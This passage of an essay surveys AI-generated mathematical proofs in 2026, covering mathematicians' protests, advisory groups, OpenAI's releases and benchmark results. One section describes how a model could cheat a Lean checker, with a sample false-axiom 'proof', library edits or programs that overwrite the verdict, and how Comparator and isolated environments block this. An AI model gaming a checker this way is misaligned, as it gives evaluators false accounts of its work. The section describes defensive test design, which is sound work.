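She then asked GPT-6 Astra what one of the proof's central components was supposed to guarantee. The model put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Within hours she could tell that the argument relied on a strange new code with a recursive construction, and she thought there was a lot to learn from it.

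Her experience suggests that an unreadable proof can become readable with work. If proofs had to be intelligible by definition, the same text would fail to be a proof one month and become one the next, with no change in its logic. It seems clearer to say that the theorem has been proved but mathematicians don't yet fully understand the proof. De Toffoli and Duede would still be right that such a proof lacks something mathematicians want.

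### A free creative activity

In *Knowledge Collapse*, a June 2026 essay for Boston Review, the number theorist Michael Harris focuses on how companies affect mathematics as work. He borrows Henri Poincaré's description of mathematics as a "free creative art" and quotes Pierre Deligne, who became a mathematician after learning that one could earn a living by playing. Harris considers mathematics one of the last kinds of unalienated labor, in which people control what they make and why. He also calls it a gift economy, because an idea counts as mathematics only if others can freely use it.

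Harris contrasts this with an email his department received in January. A company called Handshake AI offered senior mathematicians $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read and summarize research papers. The results would belong to the firm that commissioned the work, and Harris presumes the mathematicians would never learn its name. The pay is excellent, but he thinks they would have the same relation to the product as online pieceworkers who earn under $2 an hour.

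He thinks companies wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis for the prestige, which brings in investment. Computers had already confirmed it in so many cases that a proof would add nothing commercially useful, and the $1 million prize was less than Google spent on AI every ten minutes in 2025. The anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, worries that a handful of corporations are using their money to impose an impoverished view of mathematics.

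However, mathematicians did much to turn these problems into trophies. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out that mathematicians chose the Millennium Prize Problems and offered the prizes because they wanted people to work on them. OpenAI also published its October proofs for anyone to read and use, so the proofs meet Harris's test of a gift, although the models that produced them do not because OpenAI has not released them.

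People can still do mathematics for pleasure after a famous problem is solved, but they may find it harder to earn a living from it, which is the other half of Deligne's remark. If universities come to believe that AI can do the research, they may pay fewer people to do it. The money involved is small compared with the AI industry. In his essay, Harris estimates that the combined market value of mathematics-related laboratories and startups would pay for the 200 doctoral places that American programs lost that year, every year for 500 years.

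Some mathematicians felt the loss at once. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, who cried on the night of OpenAI's October release and said the company had "annihilated" his field of research. Steven Strogatz of Cornell described enormous grief but also days of exhilaration. Nguyen expects such feelings to pass. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. The comparison applies to the usefulness of an answer, which sailors needed to reach port, but many mathematicians want the search itself.

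### The Fields medallists' declaration

Terence Tao and 24 other medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on September 11, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The signatories range from Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026, and include Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Cédric Villani. By September 16 the declaration's website listed more than 7,200 names.

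The medallists write that companies are harming mathematics by pushing to use its problems as a benchmark. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers will disrupt this process. They also complain that companies rush to announce results without properly describing the methods or the earlier work behind them.

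There is evidence for the complaint about earlier work. First Proof's reviewers found the same fault in most of Astra's solutions, and Moshkovitz called many of the citations in the Unique Games paper irrelevant and confusing. Developers could fix this without giving up famous problems. Fixing the broken chain would be harder, because it depends on how many mathematicians are willing to explain results that someone else's AI found.

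In the declaration, the medallists ask mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently, but they set no rules. They acknowledge that AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical study. They wrote the declaration in about a week, and Tao regretted that there had been no time for wider consultation. He had been one of the best-known optimists about AI in mathematics. Howlett recounts in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier and now called it "that infamous advertisement".

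### The Association's protest and Aaronson's reply

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), launched in the same week, asks more of its members. They publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and may also promise to avoid AI in core mathematical activities. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) counted 1,008 members on October 21, of whom 654 had renounced AI in their research.

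On October 7, the day after OpenAI's large release, the communications group of the Association for Human Mathematics issued a protest without individual signatures. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote in the Association's *Statements* (2026). The group accused OpenAI of ignoring an advisory group of mathematicians who had told companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company and described the release of over 700 files at once as a show of power. Häggström's *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) gives the exact number as 722 papers, in 372 groups.

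The Association also described the manuscripts as "purporting" to contain solutions. That was fair for most of them, which had no complete Lean certificate at the time.

Aaronson replied on October 9. He considers it a core principle that anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve a mathematical problem. He compares the objection to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. He found no argument that leaving the problems alone would benefit the public, as opposed to the careers of some mathematicians. He also thinks nobody could enforce this, because anyone with an AI subscription will soon have similar abilities.

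Aaronson's first point answers the complaint that nobody asked for these solutions. It does not address the complaints about how companies publish, and Aaronson himself wants mathematicians to press companies to behave better. His point about enforcement is a strong argument against a ban on solving problems, but a weaker one against a boycott, because only mathematicians would have to comply. Companies would notice a large boycott if Collas is right that they have had to commission new training material from mathematicians because the published literature was not enough.

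On the public interest, the Association for Human Mathematics argues elsewhere that students are losing the chance to gain deep understanding and that journals face a surge of papers written with AI. Aaronson's reply gives this some support. He expects practical benefits from the October proofs if mathematicians come to understand their ideas, and he calls that a reason to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics. If the benefits depend on people who can understand the proofs, the public has an interest in training those people. Aaronson notes an exception for anyone happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

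## The position that AI results are welcome under rules set by mathematicians

Some mathematicians would rather set terms for AI solutions than refuse them. They want companies to publish results in a form that people can learn from, and they want their own profession to stop treating the first proof of a theorem as the most important achievement.

### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) makes this argument most fully. The essay began as a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, a few weeks before Tao signed the medallists' declaration. He set aside the question of how capable AI is and asked his audience to assume that it would soon do a reasonable share of research at a reasonable cost, and to work out what mathematicians should then want.

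Besides solving problems, mathematicians want to build theories, train students and create things of lasting beauty. Tao observes that progress on one of these aims used to bring progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem had usually found a new technique, which students learned and others applied. Hiring committees that rewarded solved problems therefore largely promoted the other aims too. Tao expects progress on one aim to stop bringing progress on the others, partly because AI companies have a financial reason to pursue whatever is easiest to count and advertise.

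He starts from the obvious goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and keeps finding faults in it. Taken literally, it would reward wrong proofs, so somebody has to verify each one. A verified proof may still be unreadable, so somebody has to write it up clearly. Other mathematicians may ignore even a clear proof, and it contributes little until they absorb it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result should enter the textbooks in its most natural form, with the right proof in place of the first one. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization. The whole chain looks like this:

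```text
find a proof → verify it → write it up clearly → get others to absorb it → fit it into the standard theory
```

AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, and Tao expects it to get better at the third. He thinks the last two will stay slow because they depend on people reaching agreement. Suppose the specialists in a field can absorb 50 important proofs a year. If they find only 40, the shortage of proofs limits the field, and it makes sense to give the best jobs to the people who find them. If AI produces 400, then 350 are left over every year, and a faster prover only adds to the backlog. Tao calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and canonicalization.

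For practical rules, Tao points to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a set of 23 recommendations from June 2026 that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. Its recommendations for individual mathematicians include disclosing their use of AI, looking for earlier ideas that deserve credit, and taking responsibility for what they publish. He adds his own rule that authors who cannot give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a program has verified the proof.

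One difficulty is that good explanations may become abundant too. Tao answers that polish can make a proof harder to learn from. A human author leaves traces of struggle, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and the reader can use these to see where to slow down. He recalls working through Jean Bourgain's papers as a frustrated young man and gradually learning how Bourgain thought. But a reader can also ask a model questions, as Moshkovitz did with the Unique Games proof, and get help where the text is obscure. If models become good at this, they could do much of the explaining for which Tao wants people to get credit. People would still have to do the learning and decide which results matter.

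### Paying only for theorems

David Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, had made a similar argument in April but put more of the blame on his former profession. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he describes an "honor code" under which definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. Like the medallists, he thinks solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which is why the code worked for so long.

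His own career illustrates the mismatch. His reputation rests on solving a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. The solution's "magic ingredient" was a definition from another preprint, which he considers the more innovative paper but never submitted to a journal. He announced the theorem he regards as his best in an informal remark on the last slide of a talk, and he never wrote down the proof. He now thinks that claiming the result took away everyone else's reason to write it up.

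Companies can have the same effect on a larger scale. In early 2026 the startup Math Inc produced a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Members of the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main shared mathematics library, had been working on the same formalization for years. Math Inc's version has about 200,000 lines and lacks the general definitions and lemmas that would let other projects reuse it. Turning it into library material would be valuable, but Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalized mathematics, advised young people to choose less shiny projects that companies were less likely to destroy.

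This case supports Tao's proposal well because it involves specific, useful work that people have lost their reason to do. It is less clear how widely mathematicians follow the honor code. A mathematics professor who commented on the essay said the colleagues he knew didn't seem to live by it and cared more about what a person brought to their intellectual community. The code may matter most in departments that compete for famous results.

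Bessis warned that all research mathematicians risked being "demonetized" within a few years if theorems remained their only official currency. He also imagined a company spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line Lean proof about a year later. The actual proof came after seven months and was more than eight times as long as the one he imagined. He had urged mathematicians to explain beforehand that theorems were never the whole point, because saying so afterwards would make them look like sore losers.

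Bessis also proposed an open-ended scale of mathematical intelligence, like the levels used for self-driving cars. Journalists could then report that a model had solved every problem on a test and still reached only level 3 out of 10. The ratings would be subjective, which he accepts because choosing the problems for a benchmark is subjective too.

### The advisory group

In September 2026, mathematicians had a chance to put their terms directly to OpenAI. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) reports that the company responded to the medallists' declaration by approaching several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead and invited others to join.

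The result was the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names nine members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Wood said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that the group would advise any AI company that needed it.

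The advisory group's urgent first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a set of new results. On September 21, the day the group went public, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model, which it had begun training on August 28, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

The members take no payment, and the Institute provides their legal, technical and communications support. Hairer writes that nobody outside the group takes part in its conversations and that, confidentiality aside, the members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public. He had signed the medallists' declaration and Gowers had refused to, so the group does not represent a single camp. Some members have ties to OpenAI. Gowers has free early access to its models, and he and Wood were among the nine mathematicians who examined its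 unit distance proof. These ties are public, and the group still opened its advice with a request that OpenAI was unlikely to welcome.

Hairer expected criticism. He concedes that nine people cannot represent all mathematicians, that companies may ignore them, and that companies will probably use their words for publicity. He joined because he could hardly complain about poor scholarship and then refuse to say how to do better. Jérôme Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted that the companies lacked advice. He said they could easily have hired mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had cared about those standards.

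### What the group asked for and what OpenAI did

The group invited comments from mathematicians and received over 600 replies. Eight days after the group's launch, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) published recommendations that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were not a random sample. The survey therefore shows that the recommendations had support beyond the group's nine members, but not that most mathematicians agreed with them.

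The group first asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. The rest of its advice was for companies that would carry on anyway. A mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated proof should treat it like any other paper, by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands the proof yet, the company should release it promptly, follow a list of technical rules, and pay for the work of understanding it, which mathematicians, not the company, should direct.

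Capucci (2026) also argues that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. A week after the group's advice, OpenAI released its 372 results and described its approach in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| The group's request | OpenAI's response on October 6 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said that it was important to continue |
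| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas, even ones the model found independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Rewrite each proof as a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and standard terms | Promised better exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and do not treat results as marketing | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring alternatives |
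| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Referred to an "internal frontier model", published 10 summaries of its reasoning and estimated the computation used |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state the status of the rest | Published Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of problems attempted |
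| Fund the work of understanding, and let existing nonprofit institutions distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, without giving an amount or saying who would choose them |
| Give mathematicians equitable access to frontier models | Said it was working to release the model responsibly |

OpenAI came closest to following the group's rules on formal proofs and on the number of problems attempted. The group may deserve little credit for the formal proofs, since OpenAI had already published Lean certificates with its ten solutions in August. OpenAI also said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. However, OpenAI's ten summaries of reasoning cover less than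 3% of the 372 results.

The group wanted an outside repository so that every paper would have a permanent identifier and every later change would be recorded. OpenAI partly met this aim with its own repository, which contains a record of corrections and withdrawals that *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites. Readers still depend on OpenAI to keep that record complete.

The clearest failure was in citations and exposition, both of which Moshkovitz criticized in the Unique Games paper. The group had argued that models can already improve both substantially, so companies should do this work before release and not leave it to mathematicians. OpenAI had only a week between the advice and the release, and the group had also asked it to publish as soon as possible. But it did not have to release all 372 results on the same day, and could have started with those that were ready.

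OpenAI defended its continued testing by saying that it wants to give scientists a model with these abilities and must evaluate the model first. Evaluation does not always require an open problem. First Proof's questions already have unpublished answers, so a company can test a model on them without taking a problem away from anyone. But there are few such questions, and every round needs a new panel of reviewers, so a company that tests every new version of a model would soon run out.

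OpenAI rejected the opening request, which the Association for Human Mathematics called the "central premise" of the group's position. But the group had written most of its recommendations assuming that companies would refuse it.

The group also differs from Tao, whose test would keep a proof unpublished until somebody could lecture on it. For results that already exist, the group's rule seems better. If OpenAI had held back the Unique Games proof, Moshkovitz could not have started learning from it that night, and other people might have spent months on a problem that was already solved. Tao's test suits journals, which have few referees and can wait.

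### Changing what departments reward

Beyond OpenAI's conduct, Tao and Bessis also want mathematicians to change how they judge one another. On October 22 and 23, Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry to work out how. They split into five working groups on evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalization, and collaboration with AI companies.

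Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the most detail on hiring and promotion. The participants still want deep expertise to come first, but they would accept more kinds of evidence for it. They say committees should give credit for good questions and conjectures, work on shared libraries, and readable explanations of verified AI proofs. Candidates might submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics. Departments could also accept research statements without future plans, which makes sense when nobody can be sure which problems will still be open in a year.

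One proposal is that doctoral committees should value a student's independent proof, or meaningful partial progress, even if AI has already produced an overlapping result. It is difficult to tell whether the student's work was independent, since the student could have read the model's proof. An oral examination can show that the student understands an argument, but it can't show who found it.

The participants want formal proofs to supplement ordinary ones, and they want subject experts to guide the work of building and maintaining reusable libraries. This would address the problem with Math Inc's 200,000 lines if departments also gave credit for the maintenance. When several people work on a paper, they could state who did the analysis, the checking and the writing, as laboratory scientists do. They would still be responsible for the paper's claims even if it passed a formal check.

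The participants recommend lasting collaborations among universities, companies and government agencies, guided by mathematicians and centered on students, whereas the Association for Human Mathematics wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Departments could offer flexible leave, joint appointments and internships so that people can move between universities and companies. The participants also want to keep room for mathematicians who prefer to work without AI.

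### What could enforce the rules

The advisory group has no power over any company, as its members acknowledge. Its influence depends on whether a company cares what mathematicians think. OpenAI evidently cares somewhat, because it sought advice after thousands of people had endorsed the medallists' declaration. It then followed parts of the advice that required relatively little of it and rejected the request that would have restricted its research.

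Journals can set conditions for anyone who needs to publish in them. They could refuse papers that don't disclose AI use, or require an author who can explain the proof, as Tao suggests. Academics would have to comply because their jobs depend on publications. But OpenAI does not need journals, because it can put hundreds of papers on its own website and get news coverage the same day.

Mathematicians can also withhold their work. Bessis cites Daniel Litt's remark that OpenAI did not know which of its solutions to First Proof's first problem set, from February 2026, were correct. Academics helped the company find out for free. Refusing to check proofs would have hurt the company then. It would hurt less now that models can write their own Lean proofs, although companies still benefit when respected mathematicians explain why a result matters.

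Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes independent funding as a way for mathematicians to keep a say in how their field develops, since companies may prefer questions that show off their models. A grant can pay people to study what they consider important, or to explain a proof that a company has left unexplained, but it cannot stop the company from publishing another unexplained proof.

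Universities control hiring and promotion, and they can change both without any company's permission. The idea is spreading, and *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, adopts Tao's account of proof abundance and recommends higher status for people who digest and communicate results. But no department can safely make the change alone. A doctoral student who spends two years explaining an AI-generated proof will apply for jobs at dozens of other universities. If their hiring committees still ask which theorems the student was first to prove, those two years will have hurt the student's career.

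## What controlled tests show about AI's mathematical ability

How much departments need to change depends partly on how much research AI can already do, and announced solutions are a poor guide to that. In his July lecture, Tao said that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions" and listed four gaps. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat his list and add a fifth. Developers announce successes but not failures. They often leave out how many attempts they made and what the attempts cost. Mathematicians may have guided the model with prompts that nobody else has seen. Part of a solution may already have been in the literature. Finally, developers don't test different models on the same problems, so nobody can say which model is better or when models first became able to solve such problems.

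### The success rate of the October release

OpenAI's October release goes some way towards filling the first gap, because the company disclosed roughly how many problems its model had attempted, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported. With the share of special cases that Leech and colleagues give, the outcomes break down as follows:

| Outcome | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
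|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution (63% of results) | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases only (27% of results) | about 100 | 2.5% |
| No published result | about 3,628 | 90.7% |

These rates depend on which problems OpenAI chose and how good its model is. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% for an earlier announcement by the company. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so the problems or the method of counting probably differed. The total number of attempts does not show whether the 3,628 failures were on harder problems than the successes.

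The 42% figure for Lean proofs is a share of manuscripts, not of the 372 results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) traces it to OpenAI's statement that 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts had complete formal proofs. Because one result can have several manuscripts, the share of results with a checked proof could be as high as 81%, if each of the 300 belonged to a different result. By October 8, two days after the release, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three over a sign error. That is a low rate of failure so far, but few people can have read many of the papers in two days.

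OpenAI disclosed only the average computation for a published result, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computation as successful ones, OpenAI paid for nearly 11 attempts per published result, or about 32 hours and roughly $1,100 to $11,000. A full solution would have taken 17 attempts. These costs are still low for a research paper.

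The cost of the ten results OpenAI released in August is easy to misread. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) "needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. This most naturally means $2,000 for all ten problems, but Collas and Willison (2026) both took it to mean $2,000 for each. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

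OpenAI has said more about human guidance. Dent reported that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so mathematicians cannot have steered the model much on those problems. In August, people helped the model turn its arguments into manuscripts after it had found them. Outsiders need to run the tests themselves to learn how two models compare or what a model can do with a given budget.

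### Conjectures that few people had tried

*OEIS Open*, by Adamczewski of Epoch AI, tested several models on the same 492 conjectures about integer sequences. A team using Google DeepMind's systems had assembled the set by asking the Gemini model to pick 500 of 2,649 open conjectures that were interesting and suitable for automated proof but not famous. A Gemini-based agent translated these into Lean, and the team dropped eight for technical reasons.

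Each model has one attempt at each conjecture and works alone, without internet access. It can use Lean, a computer algebra system and a few programming tools, and it succeeds if it proves either the conjecture or its negation. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492, or 30%. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Adamczewski then raised the limit to $200 on a random subset of 100 conjectures, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol settled 43%, but the difference means little because each score has a standard error of about five points.

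The successful attempts cost an average of only $6 to $10, depending on the model, but someone who wants conjectures settled has to pay for the failures too. If each of Opus 4.8's 345 failures ran to the $50 limit, the whole test cost nearly $19,000, or about $127 for every conjecture settled.

Adamczewski also found that the share of conjectures settled rises by roughly ten percentage points each time spending goes up tenfold, with no clear plateau within the budgets he tried. If the trend continued, raising the share from 44% to 64% would require raising the limit per conjecture from $200 to $20,000.

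Adamczewski gave models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and, separately, let them delegate work to other agents and keep notes. Neither change improved their scores. The models also did much better than AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate Google DeepMind system that evolves a population of partial proofs and had settled 44 of the same 492 conjectures. AlphaProof Nexus used a language model two or three months older than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the comparison doesn't prove that simple tools are better.

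Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and 47% concern sequences whose entries in the encyclopedia list no references or links. A score of 30% therefore shows that models can settle many questions that hardly anyone has worked on. Testing them on questions that experts have worked on for decades requires picking the problems by hand.

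### Why Bloom changed his mind about Erdős problems

Bloom had earlier objected to measuring AI progress by the number of problems solved on his website, because they vary enormously in difficulty, importance, and how hard anyone had tried to solve them. A count gives a forgotten question the same weight as one that shaped a whole field.

The test of AlphaProof Nexus shows how a score can mislead. Google DeepMind's team ran it on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalized by then, and it resolved nine. But the volunteers had split some problems into parts and added weaker or stronger variants, so the nine statements came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved. The choice of statements also depended on what volunteers had found convenient or interesting to write in Lean.

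By August 2026, AI systems had solved three Erdős problems that were famous in their fields, including the unit distance problem, so Bloom could no longer attribute AI's successes to the problems' obscurity. Epoch AI had also asked him to select the problems for FrontierMath Erdős himself. He chose 65 of the 652 that were still open, and these became its 68 conjectures. He chose only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

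Bloom's new benchmark is consistent with his old objection. An unsorted list of Erdős problems is still a poorer test than one that an expert sorted before anyone knew the results. The benchmark reflects one person's taste, as Bloom readily admits. Seven of its problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum (for example, 1, 2, 5, 7). He would be surprised if one idea settled all seven, but such an idea would raise a model's score by ten points. Another problem asks how few colors can paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark lists each possibility as a separate conjecture, so a model that found the answer would score three times.

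### How the checker stops a model from cheating

A model that cannot prove a conjecture might look for a way to make the checker accept something else. In Lean it could simply assume a contradiction:

```lean
axiom cheat : False

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := False.elim cheat
```

The first line adds a false statement to the axioms. Anything follows from a false statement, so Lean accepts this "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture and would also accept a disproof. Comparator, the checking program that Adamczewski and Bloom use, lists every axiom on which a proof depends and rejects the proof if it finds any besides Lean's standard three. The same rule catches proofs that still contain "sorry", which Lean treats as an extra axiom, and proofs that rely on the output of an ordinary program without passing it through the kernel.

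A model could also tamper with the checker. It can edit any file on the computer where it works, including Lean's library of mathematics, so it could change a definition to make the conjecture easy to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore keep two isolated environments, neither with internet access. The model works in one, and the other contains a clean copy of Lean and the trusted statement. Only the text of the model's proof passes between them, so changes to the model's own copy of Lean don't affect the check.

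That text could still be dangerous, because Lean can run programs while compiling a proof, and such a program might overwrite the real verdict with "accepted". Comparator compiles the proof in a restricted area where programs can write to very few files, and works out the verdict outside that area.

Errors in the statements are harder to rule out. Adamczewski used the OEIS statements as he found them and expects that some are wrong. When he rechecked Opus 4.8's 147 successes with Comparator, it rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that an earlier checker couldn't finish checking, so the new total was 144. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the statements came from Google DeepMind's public collection, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that AI had translated.

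### Two solutions out of 68

In the first run, in August 2026, each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Two Claude models (Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) and two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. If the other 66 attempts cost $300 each, the run cost about $20,300, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

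Astra's budget was larger than the rules allowed. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high as Astra's. The failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. Astra also disproved problem 1 in this run, but Epoch AI did not count the result because it had cost $405. Excluding it is sensible but imperfect, since Astra might have worked differently if it had been given the correct budget.

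Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings. Over all the attempts, including the first run, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ in a set of n numbers whose subsets all have different sums? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
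| 74 | Can a network that is always very close to two-colorable still need infinitely many colors? | No, if it is close enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from a large set have many different prime factors in total? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every fraction from 1 up to 2 occur as a growth rate in a certain problem about networks? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

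Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The task is to choose n whole numbers, keeping the largest as small as possible, so that no two different selections from them have the same total. Powers of 2 work, for example 1, 2, 4, 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6, 7 also work, and their largest is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets where it was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the percentage can be as small as one likes, although its proof doesn't show how large n must be.

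All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The three extra solutions therefore cost about $67,000 each, nearly seven times as much as each of the first two. As with the integer sequences, spending more helped, but with diminishing returns. Epoch AI tried 56 of the unsolved conjectures two to five times each, 172 attempts in total, without success.

Repeated attempts also help show how much the score of 2 out of 68 depends on luck. For a random sample of 68 problems, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 0.4% to 10%. A model with a true success rate of 3% would solve none of the 68 about one time in eight, so the benchmark scores alone do not prove that Astra is better than the other four models. But Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time Epoch AI tried them, always for less than $300, while each of the other models failed at both. Astra's advantage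 on these two problems looks real, and the main uncertainty is how it would do on others of similar importance.

Bloom's first impression was that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three different arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also used three. He thinks it will take time to judge properly how different the arguments are.

Epoch AI's *AI in math* supports Astra's lead with a wider range of tests. In September, Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index. It did not lead in software engineering, another field where computers can check much of the work. On Epoch AI's index for that field, Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

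By October 29, Epoch AI's page for the benchmark listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, including Astra's five. Many of the 17 came from OpenAI's October release. A quarter of the list had been solved within about two months, although nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts this took. On September 1, Epoch AI had called AI breakthroughs on such problems "real but still fairly uncommon". That fairly described what a $300 budget bought at the time, but the strongest unreleased systems could soon do much more.

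Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores as well. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages, and Epoch AI cites a complete Lean version of 1.2 million lines. Most of that length comes from proving from scratch a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library, which the paper could cite in a sentence. A model might find a correct argument for an Erdős problem but use up its budget before it could formalize the background.

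### Tests that ask for an object

Wang and colleagues' HorizonMath benchmark and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems avoid this burden because they require an object, such as a graph or a formula, rather than a Lean proof. In the Epoch AI benchmark, each model gets four attempts at a problem, with a limit of a million output tokens per attempt. According to Epoch AI, a mathematician must confirm any answer the checking program accepts before it counts towards the main score.

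Besides suiting only a narrow range of problems, this method requires somebody to write a reliable checking program for each problem or type of problem. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. HorizonMath compares formulas with long decimals, so a model could pass by copying the decimal into its answer or calculating it numerically. Wang and colleagues use a language model to reject such answers. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of its open problems have no solution of the required kind. In Lean, a model that suspects a conjecture is false can at least try to disprove it.

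*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) identifies a kind of problem for which neither format is enough. Its benchmark, qtBench, has 29 open problems in which the task is to find a natural rule that explains a pattern of numbers. A solved example concerns staircase paths that go from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner without crossing the diagonal. There are five such paths on a 3 × 3 grid, and the coefficients of a polynomial from algebra, 1 + 2q + q² + q³, give the number of paths that should have each value: one path has the value 0, two have 1, one has 2 and one has 3. The natural rule is to count the whole squares between the path and the diagonal, and it works for grids of every size.

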